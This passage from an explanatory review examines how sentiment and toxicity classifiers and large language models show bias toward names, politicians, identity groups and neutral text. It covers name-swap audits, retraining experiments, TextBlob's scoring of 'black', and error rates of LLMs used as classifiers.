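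Label distance measures how often a name changes the label. Suppose the classifier labels a comment negative if it scores 0.5 or higher. With the pronouns, "I can't stand her" and "She arrived late" are negative. With "Ada", "She cancelled the show" becomes negative too. Two of the three comments that are negative in either version are negative in both, so the distance is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. With "Ben", only "I can't stand her" is negative, so the distance is 1 − 1/2, or 0.50. The average over both names is 0.42. "Ben" has the larger label distance, although it hardly changes the average score, because "She arrived late" was close to the cutoff.

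### Results by type of comment

Both classifiers reacted to names in all four collections:

| Comments from | Sentiment deviation | Toxicity deviation | Sentiment range | Toxicity range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, public figures | 0.083 | 0.025 | 0.420 | 0.118 |
| Reddit | 0.072 | 0.022 | 0.376 | 0.107 |
| Fitocracy | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.364 | 0.103 |
| Facebook, politicians | 0.070 | 0.022 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

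The sentiment figures are more than three times as large as the toxicity figures, but the sentiment scale is twice as long. Adjusted for scale, the sentiment classifier was about 1.6 to 1.8 times as sensitive to names as the toxicity classifier. The type of comment made little difference, except that names mattered somewhat more in comments to public figures. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not investigate why.

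A sentiment range of 0.36 would be enough to change many labels. Under the cutoffs of −0.05 and 0.05 that some researchers use, a comment could be labelled negative with one name and positive with another. However, the range compares only the two most extreme names, and the public has strong opinions about the people on the list. Ordinary names might well produce smaller differences.

Prabhakaran and colleagues published name-by-name results for toxicity scores on text from Reddit. Some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The names of politicians and actors tended to produce higher toxicity scores than those of musicians and athletes.

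The label distance for toxicity was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the cutoff. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that a name could change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic. The share of all comments that change is smaller, because the measure leaves out comments labelled non-toxic in both versions. The distance stays high at strict cutoffs, although names shifted the scores of clearly toxic comments less than those of milder ones (the correlation was −0.48). This is probably because so few comments pass a strict cutoff that a small number of changes produces a large distance.

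### What the design adds to a profile

A prediction profile of a senator's name would mostly reflect the political arguments in which senators are mentioned. A singer's name would get a more positive profile even from a classifier that treated both names alike. As in any swap test, putting both names into the same 1,000 comments removes these differences in context. It also gives rare names as many sentences as common ones.

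Tests for bias should compare names with each other, because replacing anything in a real text can shift the score. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, replaced the names in 8,891 English tweets with common names from various countries and ran a multilingual model related to Twitter-roBERTa on the edited tweets. Even British names increased the number of negative labels by 5.4% compared with the original tweets, which Barriere and Cifuentes suspect is because the edited tweets were slightly unnatural. Moroccan names increased it by 4.2%, which could have been mistaken for prejudice against Moroccans if no other names had been tested.

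Some sentences should get a different score when the name changes, such as Prabhakaran and colleagues' examples "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". They argue that averages over many comments still reveal systematic bias, which is reasonable as long as such comparisons are rare. Changing the name can also make a sentence false, as when another name follows "US President". Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, therefore selected 450 news sentences that would make sense with any politician and inserted 1,319 politicians' names into each.

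Elbouanani and colleagues measure inconsistency by the entropy of the labels, a standard measure of how mixed they are. If a sentence gets the same label with every name, its entropy is 0. If 90% of the names yield "neutral" and 10% "negative", it is about 0.47 bits. The average over all sentences is the classifier's inconsistency. Unlike score sensitivity, this figure doesn't show which names get more positive labels, so they also compare average scores by political alignment.

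### Polish politicians

A swap test can show that a classifier favours some names, but not where it learned to. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models*, looked for the source of this bias in a model their own laboratory built. They later published the study in a journal as *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* (2025).

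The model predicts how positive a Polish text is on a scale from 0 to 100. It is a Polish version of RoBERTa, trained further on about 8,000 political posts from social media. Twenty psychology students had rated the posts, with five rating each one. On posts outside the training data, the model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the human ratings, so it was a good model by the usual standard.

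Plisiecki and colleagues tested the names of 24 well-known politicians from five parties or coalitions. They ran each name on its own, in eight neutral sentences such as "[Name] went to the store to buy groceries", and in eight political ones such as "[Name] is a staunch supporter of free trade agreements". On their own, the names scored between 42.3 and 56.6.

They then used regression to estimate how much of the variation between politicians could be explained by party and gender. They gave more weight to politicians mentioned often in the training posts and left out two who were never mentioned. Party and gender explained 66.5% of the variance for names alone, 52% in neutral sentences and 66.2% in political sentences.

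Those percentages overstate the relationship, because a regression with five explanatory variables and only 22 politicians explains about 24% of the variance on average even when the variables are unrelated to the scores. The adjusted figures, which allow for this, are 55%, 37% and 56%. But in a permutation test, which shuffles the scores among the politicians many times, results this strong came up in only 0.8%, 4.9% and 1.8% of shuffles.

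The gender result depends on two women, Elżbieta Witek and Beata Szydło, both from United Right, the right-wing coalition then in government. Their names scored almost ten points higher than those of the coalition's men, and higher than the opposition's average. When party is the only predictor in the regression, the explained variance for names falls to 49% and the probability rises to 5.1%. So the audit shows that the model scored United Right's men low, but it can't show how the model treats women in politics.

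### Retraining without the politicians

To find out whether the training posts were responsible, Plisiecki and colleagues removed the 459 posts that mentioned any of the politicians, less than 6% of the total, and trained the model again. The share of variance explained by party and gender fell in all three tests:

| Test | All posts | Without the politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 66.5% | 42.1% |
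| Neutral sentences | 52.0% | 22.4% |
| Political sentences | 66.2% | 10.4% |

None of the three results for the retrained model is significant at the 5% level. The figures for the sentences are no higher than unrelated variables would produce. The figure for names alone, 42%, is still well above what unrelated variables would produce, and the probability of getting it by chance is 7.6%. Some bias therefore probably remained, though the evidence is weak.

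The next table gives the scores of each party's names, in points above the men of United Right:

| Group | All posts | Without the politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| New Left | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| United Right, women | 9.8 | 6.5 |

Most of the change came from United Right's men, whose average score rose from 45.4 to 49.5. Civic Coalition stayed at about 51. The removed posts had evidently lowered the model's scores for the governing politicians but done little to raise those of their largest rival.

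Removing the posts left some traces of the politicians. The politician mentioned most often was Jarosław Kaczyński, and some of the remaining posts mentioned his late twin brother Lech, a former president from the same party. The model may also have learned associations with these names before it was trained on any ratings.

Retraining can also change a model's biases by accident. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, found that bias varied substantially between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, even when accuracy stayed the same. Removing 459 random posts and retraining the model, several times over, would have shown how much of the drop this variation could explain. Plisiecki and colleagues don't report this comparison, but the drop was large and occurred in all three tests, which makes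 an accident less likely.

### Were the annotators to blame?

Plisiecki and colleagues trace the bias to the annotators. In their account, annotators rated posts about politicians they disliked as more negative than the wording justified. They would have done this without noticing, since they had been instructed to rate the emotion in the text and not their own reactions. The model was then trained on posts with similar wording but different ratings, and learned to associate the difference with the politician's name.

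The retraining experiment fits this account, but it would fit another equally well, because deleting a post removes both its wording and its rating. If people really wrote more harshly about the government, often with sarcasm that the annotators understood and the model didn't, the model would also have learned to use the names as a clue, and it would be biased even though the ratings were fair.

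Plisiecki and colleagues try to exclude this possibility by showing that the average rating of the posts about a politician explains only 17.5% of the variance in the name scores. But the same annotators produced those ratings, so a low average could reflect either harsh posts or prejudiced annotators. The researchers also take the annotators' merely moderate agreement as a sign that the bias was not in the texts, but annotators who shared a political dislike should have agreed more. Their comparison with opinion polls is more useful. Public trust in a politician explains only 19.5% of the variance, so the model was not simply reproducing the politicians' general popularity.

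Five months after the rating work, 15 of the 20 annotators answered two questions about their politics. All 15 agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, 13 of them strongly. Five favoured reducing income differences, five opposed it and five were undecided. New Left scored about three points lower than Confederation, the most conservative party, though it should have scored well above it if these views had shaped the ratings. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have disliked the government more than they liked any particular programme. That is plausible, but nobody asked the annotators about the government. In the journal version, Plisiecki and colleagues moved the survey to an appendix and called its evidence tentative.

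A better test would hide the names while people rate the posts, then put them back before training the model. If the model no longer favoured the opposition, the cause would be the annotators' knowledge of who was meant. If it still did, the wording of the posts would be a better explanation.

Plisiecki and colleagues advise treating trained sentiment models as biased until someone shows otherwise, and checking their results with a word list. Such a check makes sense for politicians, because a list of emotional words doesn't include their names. It is less helpful for identity terms, which some lists score as negative. The researchers don't recommend removing posts as a remedy, because a developer can't delete every text that might carry an opinion.

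Plisiecki (2026), in *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, tried to keep the names from the model altogether. One program rates the emotion of each word, and a second combines the ratings using the grammar of the sentence, without access to the words. Party and gender then explained only 8% to 14% of the variance in the politicians' scores, less than unrelated variables would on average. The method was less accurate than the RoBERTa model, with a correlation with human ratings of 0.72, compared with 0.88 for RoBERTa and 0.57 for a plain word list.

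The new model still gave the politicians different scores. For names alone, the variation not explained by party and gender was about twice as large as in the original model, and the two women still scored about eight points above the men of their coalition. Some of this probably comes from the program that rates single words, which has to rate names too. With so much variation between individuals, the test could easily miss a difference of a few points between parties.

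### Bengali classifiers

A study of one model and one group of annotators can't show whether labels generally matter more than the underlying model. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) varied both in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* They found 19 datasets of Bengali texts with sentiment labels and trained two models on each, producing 38 classifiers. The models were multilingual BERT, which was first trained on text in 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which was first trained on Bengali text.

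They tested gender, religion and nationality with sentences from an existing collection. Most came in pairs that differed only in the group they named. There were 25,396 pairs for gender, 11,724 for religion and 13,528 for nationality. Other sentences only implied the group, through a first name, a word for a relative or a regional expression. For example, Bengali speakers in Bangladesh usually call water "pani", while those in India usually call it "jol". One classifier scored "Water is an important element of the environment" 0.98 out of 1 with "pani" and 0.11 with "jol".

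The table counts the classifiers that gave one group significantly higher scores:

| Higher scores for | Multilingual BERT | BanglaBERT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Women | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Muslims | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Hindus | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Neither | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Bangladeshis | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Indians | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Neither | 3 | 6 | 9 |

With thousands of pairs, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so these counts are little guide to how strong the biases were. When Das and colleagues compared labels instead of scores, they found a reliable connection with gender in 9 of the 38 classifiers, with religion in 12 and with nationality in 9. That test was less sensitive because it ignored the pairing of the sentences, but the lower counts still suggest that many of the score differences were small.

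BanglaBERT produced more classifiers without a clear bias, which supports using models trained for a particular language. However, most of its classifiers still favoured one group.

A dataset's bias with one model is a poor guide to its bias with the other. For example, the datasets D1 and D6 produced classifiers that favoured women with multilingual BERT and men with BanglaBERT. Across the three kinds of identity, datasets gave a clear direction of bias with both models in 37 cases, and the two directions agree in 25. About 22 would agree even if the choice of dataset made no difference, because most classifiers favoured men, Muslims and Bangladeshis.

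Das and colleagues conclude that bias arises from the combination of dataset and model. The reversals could also be accidents of training, since bias can vary a lot between runs. Das and colleagues used a fixed random seed, and repeating the training with other seeds would show which reversals are stable.

They also asked whether the classifiers favoured the groups that the datasets' developers belonged to. Developers of 12 datasets answered a survey, and the tests found no significant relationship for gender (*p* = 0.77), religion (*p* = 0.27) or nationality (*p* = 1.0).

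This null result provides almost no evidence. All the developers who answered were Bangladeshi, so they couldn't be compared with developers of other nationalities. All the datasets came from Muslim developers, though one dataset also had an agnostic developer. Of the 24 classifiers trained on these datasets, 12 favoured Bangladeshis and 5 favoured Indians, as one would expect if developers passed on their own perspective, but datasets by Indian developers might have produced the same pattern. Only gender allowed a real comparison, and women had developed just three of the datasets.

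A developer's background is also an indirect measure of the opinions in the labels, because developers choose the texts and write the instructions, but other people may do the labelling. The survey therefore doesn't test the explanation that Plisiecki and colleagues propose.

### Human labels or earlier training

The Polish audit attributes the skew to the labelled posts. The main alternative is that it came from the model's earlier training on general text, as the skew in Speer's name scores did.

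Barriere and Cifuentes found signs of the same process in newer models. They compared versions of the same tweet that differed only in the names, and measured how unexpected each version was to the language model. Versions with more unexpected names tended to get a lower probability of a positive label. The correlation was −0.14, so unfamiliarity explains only about 2% of the variation. What a model has learned about particular names may matter more. In an emotion classifier, Moroccan names increased the number of tweets labelled as angry by 60%, while Turkish names increased it by 5%.

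Elbouanani and colleagues tested seven language models that classified sentiment from instructions, without training on the study's sentiment labels. The models still gave higher scores to politicians of the centre and left than to those of the right and far right, and the difference was greater in the larger models. This suggests that the difference came from earlier training, but developers also adjust such models using people's ratings of their answers, so human opinions may have entered at that stage too.

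The most direct comparison of the two sources comes from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews in five languages and tested them with sentences modelled on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. For each language they built three versions:

| Version | General text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A | The same language | The same language |
| B | Many languages | The same language |
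| C | Many languages | English |

A difference between A and B must come from the general text, and a difference between B and C from the labelled reviews. Changing the general text usually had the larger effect. It caused most of the change in gender bias in Japanese, German, Spanish and English, and a very large increase in racial bias in German. But the English reviews had more effect on gender bias in Chinese and on bias against immigrants in Spanish.

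The experiment probably understates how much labels can bias a classifier. Its labels were star ratings that reviewers gave to products they had bought, so no annotator had to judge a text about a politician or group they disliked. The experiment also compares one kind of general text with another, so it doesn't measure how much bias either kind contributes in total.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different names. The Polish training posts mentioned some politicians dozens of times, often enough for the ratings to shape what the model learned about them. A Moroccan first name may hardly appear in a few thousand labelled English tweets, so the model has to rely on what it learned before that training. If so, removing the labelled texts that contain a name should help with people the dataset mentions often and do almost nothing for everyone else.

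Developers can also reduce the bias by substituting names, without knowing where the bias came from. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest scoring a text with many names and averaging the results. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country. This removed most of the political differences and slightly improved accuracy in most cases. Women's names still scored a little higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower, because an invented name still suggests a gender and an origin.

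## Sentiment scores used to measure bias in text collections and language models

Many researchers run a sentiment tool over every sentence that contains a word such as "Muslim" or "black", average the scores, and treat the result as a fact about the texts, or about the language model that wrote them. This average is a prediction profile, so topic, word senses and repeated authors can distort it. Researchers auditing a classifier use the same scores to find its errors, but this method treats those errors as findings about the texts or the model.

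### Nine collections and one low score

Language models learn from collections of web pages, books and papers that are far too large for anyone to read. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten of these collections and counted what was in them. One of their analyses measured the sentiment around words for gender, religion and race. They used pronouns for gender and the names of several major religions for religion. For race, they paired each term with a word for people, as in "black man" or "black people", which excludes most sentences where "black" or "white" describes the color of an object.

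Each matching sentence was scored from −1 to 1 with TextBlob, the word-list tool, and the scores were averaged for each term in each collection. One collection was left out because it consists of program code. In the other nine, most terms had neutral or weakly positive averages. The exception was "black", which scored lower in all nine.

One reason to use such a simple tool is its lower cost. On C4, a filtered collection of web pages, the analysis took almost 12 hours on a machine with 224 processors. It cost about $110, a quarter of what the researchers spent on all their analyses of that collection. A classifier like BERT would have cost far more.

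The nine collections do not independently confirm that people generally write more negatively about Black people, because some of the collections overlap. Half of the distinct documents in RedPajama come from C4, and half of those in OpenWebText are also in a collection called the Pile. Two of the nine consist of academic papers, and one is a cleaned version of the other. The same tool also scored all nine collections, so a fault in how it treats "black" would affect every result.

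### The Pile, scored twice

An earlier analysis of one of these collections had different results. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) introduced the collection, which has 22 parts and totals 825 gibibytes, in *The Pile* and examined it for bias. They also searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", but they used SentiWordNet to score the words in the same sentence as the phrase.

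| | Gao and colleagues | Elazar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | Words that occur with the term | The whole sentence, including the term |
| Word list | SentiWordNet | TextBlob's |
| Most terms | Weakly negative | Neutral or weakly positive |
| "Black" | Lowest of the racial groups, at −0.15 | Lower in all nine collections |

Gao and colleagues found negative averages for every racial group. They think this probably comes from the contexts in which such phrases appear, since news articles often describe a suspect as, for example, an "asian man". Even if they are right, that doesn't explain why TextBlob gave most terms a neutral or positive average in the same collection. Elazar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the method of averaging.

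An invented example shows that the averaging method alone can reverse the sign. A collection contains three short sentences with one positive word each, scored 0.5, and one long crime report with six negative words, each scored −0.5. If every text counts equally, the average is (3 × 0.5 − 0.5) / 4, or 0.25. If every scored word counts equally, it is (3 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5) / 9, or −0.17. Both calculations use the same texts and word scores, but the two studies also differed in their word lists.

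So the sign of such an average is very weak evidence of how people write about a group. Comparing groups within one study is safer, and in that comparison the two studies agree on "black".

The scores for religious terms need similar caution. In the Pile, "Buddhist" had the highest average and "Jew" the lowest, which Gao and colleagues connect with the word's history as an insult. Motherboard suggested a similar explanation for results from Google's service. Gao and colleagues also found that "religious" often occurs near "atheist", because a count of neighbouring words includes words that don't describe atheists.

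### What TextBlob's word list says about "black"

TextBlob took its word list from Pattern, an older program library. According to Moro's *Counting Feeling*, Pattern's developers collected the 1,000 most frequent adjectives in Dutch book reviews and scored them by hand, then did the same for other languages, including English. The scores therefore reflect how a few people judged these words in the context of book reviews.

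The list gives separate scores for separate meanings. A copy of the file, Debian's *en-sentiment.xml*, has these entries:

| Word | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| black | belonging to a dark-skinned racial group | 0.0 |
| black | extremely dark | −0.4 |
| black | the darkest colour | −0.1 |
| white | the lightest colour | 0.0 |

TextBlob's word list correctly scores "black" as neutral when it describes people, but TextBlob never applies that score by itself. *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?*, a walkthrough of the program's source code, explains that TextBlob averages the scores of all a word's meanings when it loads the list. TextBlob also converts text to lower case, so every occurrence of "Black" or "black" gets (0 − 0.4 − 0.1) / 3, or −0.167.

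Searching for pairs such as "black people" excluded most sentences that used words like "black" for a colour, but the tool's scores still included the colour senses of those words.

TextBlob ignores words that aren't on its list and averages the scores of the rest, so "My neighbour is black" gets −0.17 and "My neighbour is white" gets 0. Negating a word multiplies its score by −0.5, so "My neighbour is not black" gets 0.08.

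Longer sentences dilute the effect without removing it. Suppose a sentence has *k* other listed words whose scores add up to *S*. Then its score is

(*S* − 0.167) / (*k* + 1) with "black", and *S* / (*k* + 1) with "white".

The difference is 0.167 / (*k* + 1), whatever the sentence says:

| Other listed words | "Black" scores lower by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.033 |

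A collection of 1,000 sentences about black people might contain 300 with no other listed word, 300 with one, 200 with two and 200 with three. Changing "black" to "white" in every sentence would raise the average sentiment score by 0.09, even if none of the sentences were hostile.

A term missing from the list has a further advantage because it doesn't enter the average. If the only listed word in a sentence besides the group term scores 0.6, the sentence scores 0.6 when the group term is unlisted. It scores 0.3 with "white", because the zero for "white" counts toward the average, and 0.22 with "black". A ranking of groups by TextBlob score thus depends partly on which of their names the list includes.

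TextBlob shares this problem with sentimentr, another word-list tool. In 2021 a user reported on GitHub that sentimentr labelled "black" negative and "white" positive, while all other colours and races were neutral. The user thought the labels probably came from phrases like "black sheep" and "white knight". In a study that used sentimentr, both labels would widen the measured gap between texts about Black and white people.

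Deleting the two colour senses of "black" could repair TextBlob's score for that word, but a similar deletion wouldn't work for "blind", which TextBlob also scores as negative. Debian's file has three entries for "blind", one meaning "unable to see" and two figurative, and it gives all three −0.5.

### How much is left for the text to explain

The gap between "black" and "white" in a collection has two parts, which the formula separates:

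gap = (average of *S* / (*k* + 1) for "black" − the same average for "white") − 0.167 × (average of 1 / (*k* + 1) for "black")

The part in the first brackets depends on the other words in the sentences, so it reflects the text, at least as far as the word list can measure it. The last part comes from the tool and would remain even if people wrote about both groups in exactly the same way. The formula leaves out negations and sentences that use "black" twice. Elazar and colleagues describe no correction for the last part, but it would be easy to set the score of "black" to zero and rerun the analysis to see how much of the gap remains.

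I expect the gap for "black" to shrink considerably, but it may not vanish. A fixed penalty for the word would explain why the result is so uniform across texts as different as scientific papers and image captions. However, the Pile analysis used a different word list and scored only the surrounding words, and "black" still came last. The words most strongly tied to it included "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". This is better evidence of a real difference in the text than the nine TextBlob averages.

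Even a real difference wouldn't necessarily mean hostility. "Unarmed" probably comes from reports of police shootings and "civil" from writing about civil rights, and writers on these subjects often side with the people they describe. An article that condemns a racist attack has to mention the attack. Scores based on a word list can reflect the grim subject, but not whom the writer blames.

The search also has faults. The scoring program, which the code site Rust Digger reproduces, looks for the racial pairs as strings of letters, so "black man" also matches "black mannequin" and "black mantelpiece", and a few phrases in which "black" is a colour are still counted. The search is also case-sensitive, although TextBlob is not, so "black people" misses "Black people", the spelling that many American newspapers adopted in 2020. If writers who capitalize the word tend to write about different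 things, or more respectfully, leaving out their sentences could lower the average. Reading a few hundred of the matched sentences would show whether either fault matters.

### How books describe men and women

A corrected average can still miss a clear difference. For example, *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019) studied which adjectives describe nouns for men and women, such as "king", "wife" and "boy", in 3.5 million digitized books. A parser had matched each adjective to the noun it describes, so in "the brave man and his wife" only "man" is paired with "brave". This produced about 37 million noun-adjective pairs and removed the "religious atheist" problem.

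Their statistical model starts from how common an adjective is in general and adjusts that for the noun it describes. The probability of adjective *a*, given a noun and a sentiment, is proportional to

exp(*m* + *g* + *q* + *l*)

where *m* stands for the adjective's general frequency and the other three terms are adjustments for the noun's gender, for singular or plural, and for the noun itself without its gender. The last one matters because an adjective may be typical of stewards and stewardesses alike, and then says nothing about gender. Each adjustment can differ by sentiment. The books carry no sentiment labels, so the researchers used a sentiment lexicon to steer the model towards a positive, negative or neutral reading of each adjective. Without the sentiments and the extra adjustments, the ranking would be the same as one by pointwise mutual information, the measure that favours rare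 words.

These are some of the adjectives that the model tied to each gender:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | faithful, responsible, adventurous, worthy, brave | pretty, beautiful, lovely, charming, sweet |
| Negative | unjust, violent, weak, evil, stupid | horrible, notorious, dreary, ugly, weird |

Hoyle and colleagues found that men in books tend to be praised for their behavior and women for their appearance. Positive adjectives for women were significantly more often about the body than those for men (*p* < 0.03). Overall sentiment did not differ significantly, so average sentiment alone would have missed this pattern.

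Gao and colleagues found that the average sentiment around "he" and "she" in the Pile was about equal, although "military" and "criminal" were associated more with "he", and "married" and "happy" more with "she".

If "brave" mostly describes men in the books, a prediction profile of "brave" computed from them will consist mostly of sentences about men, and a classifier trained on them will have had few examples of brave women. Any difference in how the classifier scores brave men and brave women could easily go unnoticed in the profile. Swapping "man" and "woman" after "brave" would reveal it.

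Some of these patterns surely reflect older usage, because the researchers pooled books from all years, and adjectives like "feudal" and "maiden" rank high on their neutral lists. They also used a lexicon to sort words into positive and negative, so any errors in it affect the results. The finding about bodies depends on the lexicon less than an average sentiment score would, since few people would dispute that "lovely" is a compliment.

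### Scoring what a language model writes

The same method can test a language model. The researcher has the model continue sentences that differ in only one word, then compares the sentiment of the continuations. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed this approach in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, using openings that varied a country, an occupation or a first name. One opening described a friend as either a baker or an accountant.

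Researchers can compare whole distributions of sentiment scores, because two groups can have the same average while one gets more extreme texts. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which one set of scores has to move to match the other. Suppose three continuations about bakers score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and three about accountants score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The averages differ by about 0.03, but each baker score has to move by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1.

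The distance also reflects the classifier's errors. If a language model wrote texts about bakers and accountants that were identical except for the occupation, and the classifier scored every text with "baker" 0.05 too low, the distance would be 0.05 and would be mistaken for bias in the language model.

Huang and colleagues knew that sentiment classifiers can be biased, so they used three scorers: Google's sentiment service, a BERT classifier trained on film reviews, and a count of opinion words from Hu and Liu's list. The count gives a text with *p* positive and *n* negative words a score of *p* / (*p* + *n*), or 0.5 if it has neither. It scores "not happy" as positive, but they included it because words like "baker" and the names of countries don't affect the score. The precaution was sensible, since the classifier that rated France far above Afghanistan was trained on the same kind of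 film reviews as their BERT classifier.

Agreement between three scorers supports a result only if they don't share the same bias. Two classifiers trained on similar text may well give the same countries unduly low scores. A difference that also appears in the word count is much less likely to come from the classifiers.

Huang and colleagues also had people rate some of the texts. A check of this kind is necessary, but a high rate of agreement isn't enough to clear the classifier. Say a language model writes 1,000 texts about each of two groups, and people call 400 of each set negative (the figures are invented):

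| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative according to people | 400 | 400 |
| Wrongly called negative by the classifier | 80 | 120 |
| Negative texts that the classifier misses | 80 | 40 |
| Negative according to the classifier | 400 | 480 |
| Agreement with people | 84% | 84% |

The classifier agrees with people equally often for both groups, but it still makes the language model look eight points more negative about group B. This distortion depends on the excess of errors in one direction over the other within each group. Researchers who already collect human labels could report this excess without extra work if they label enough texts about each group.

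DeepMind used the same kind of comparison for Gopher, its language model with 280 billion parameters, and extended it to race and religion (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Scaling Language Models*, 2021). Sentiment scores are more likely to mislead for words about race and religion than for a word like "baker", because many sentiment tools react to the identity words themselves.

The simplest protection is to leave the identity word out of the text being scored. Hutchinson and colleagues did this when they tested BERT. They used Google's sentiment service to score only the words that BERT suggested and left out the phrase referring to the disabled person.

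With longer texts, a researcher can replace every mention of the group with the same neutral word, such as "person", before scoring. Other clues may remain, such as a mosque's name or a mention of a wheelchair ramp, and these may also affect the classifier's score. Scoring the texts with and without the replacement would at least show how much of a supposed bias in the language model comes from the effect of the word for the group on the classifier.

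## Large language models used as sentiment classifiers

Large language models can classify sentiment from a written instruction alone, but they often label neutral text positive or negative. They could make this mistake with any plain statement about a person, such as "My neighbour is deaf".

### Error rates on neutral tweets and comments

In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had five language models label 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments as negative, neutral or positive, without giving the models any examples. People had already marked all of these texts neutral, so any other label counts as an error. For comparison, they also ran a RoBERTa model trained on labelled tweets. The table gives the percentage of neutral texts that each model mislabelled.

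| Model | Tweets, as positive | Tweets, as negative | Tweets, total | Reddit, as positive | Reddit, as negative | Reddit, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 17.1 | 54.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 75.7 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 10.6 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 90.2 | 25.8 | 60.4 | 86.2 |
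| RoBERTa | 14.3 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 43.2 | 57.2 |

Chen and colleagues report that all five language models tended to err towards positive on tweets and towards negative on Reddit. Their figures support this for Reddit, but on tweets GPT-4 Turbo erred slightly more often towards negative, and DeepSeek's errors were almost evenly split.

Choosing among the three labels at random would mislabel about 67% of neutral texts. Only GPT-4 Turbo did better than that, and only on tweets. The models seem to avoid the neutral label in general, so their error rates could be high even if no particular word caused the errors.

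The instructions may have contributed to the errors. Chen and colleagues tried six versions, which differed in wording and label order, and the error rates varied little between them (standard deviation 4 to 6 points). But none defined "neutral" or gave an example of it. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that including a single neutral example in the instruction made models assign the neutral label more often.

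### What people mean by "neutral"

The error rates also depend on the human labels, and people apply "neutral" less consistently than "positive" or "negative". When Potts and colleagues had film-review sentences relabelled, a majority of the new raters confirmed 83% of the positive labels and 84% of the negative ones, but only 19% of the neutral ones. A classifier that matched the new raters perfectly would therefore have an error rate of 73% on the sentences first labelled "neutral", about as high as the language models' rates. This figure excludes sentences that the new raters found mixed or disagreed on.

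The labels on the tweets must be more consistent than that, since RoBERTa reproduced 73% of the neutral ones. Unreliable labels alone can't explain why the language models did so much worse. But RoBERTa had been trained on many examples of what these annotators called neutral, and the language models had not.

RoBERTa lost much of its advantage on Reddit, where its error rate was 57.2%, compared with 21.0% for a similar model trained on the Reddit labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that biases from RoBERTa's earlier training on general text re-emerged. The two sets of annotators may also have used "neutral" differently. The Reddit annotators chose from a list of emotions, so "neutral" meant that a comment expressed no emotion. A negative judgement such as "The update made it slower" could be neutral by that standard.

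Neutral text can be as easy to classify as other text. Potts and colleagues trained a model partly on their own labels, which separate "no sentiment" from "mixed sentiment". On new sentences labelled the same way, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 84 out of 100 for neutral and 80 for each of the other labels. On the film-review sentences with their original labels, it scored only 45 for neutral. The new sentences were easier in one respect, because Potts and colleagues tested only those on which at least four of five raters had agreed.

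### Linking the errors to kinds of words

Chen and colleagues suspect that language models associate certain words with good or bad feeling and ignore the neutral tone around them. To look for such words, they used LIWC, a program with word lists for psychological and everyday categories. They tested 24 categories, including family, religion and achievement.

For each category, they calculated the share of a text's words that belong to it. A 20-word tweet with one family word has a share of 5%. They left out texts with no words from the category and sorted the rest by share into up to 50 bins, with narrower bins for smaller shares. They dropped bins with fewer than ten texts. In each remaining bin, they calculated how often a model had wrongly chosen "positive" and how often it had wrongly chosen "negative". They then assigned each bin's error rates to every text in it and computed the correlation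 between the texts' shares and these rates.

Each category has 12 possible correlations per collection, one for each combination of six models and two directions of error. The table shows how many were significant for the categories closest to identity and human qualities, and the range of their absolute values on Reddit.

| Category | Tweets | Reddit | Size on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 7 | 10 | 0.29–0.87 |
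| Female | 3 | 6 | 0.32–0.71 |
| Male | 6 | 12 | 0.45–0.78 |
| Religion | 2 | 8 | 0.26–0.79 |
| Achievement | 4 | 10 | 0.62–0.89 |

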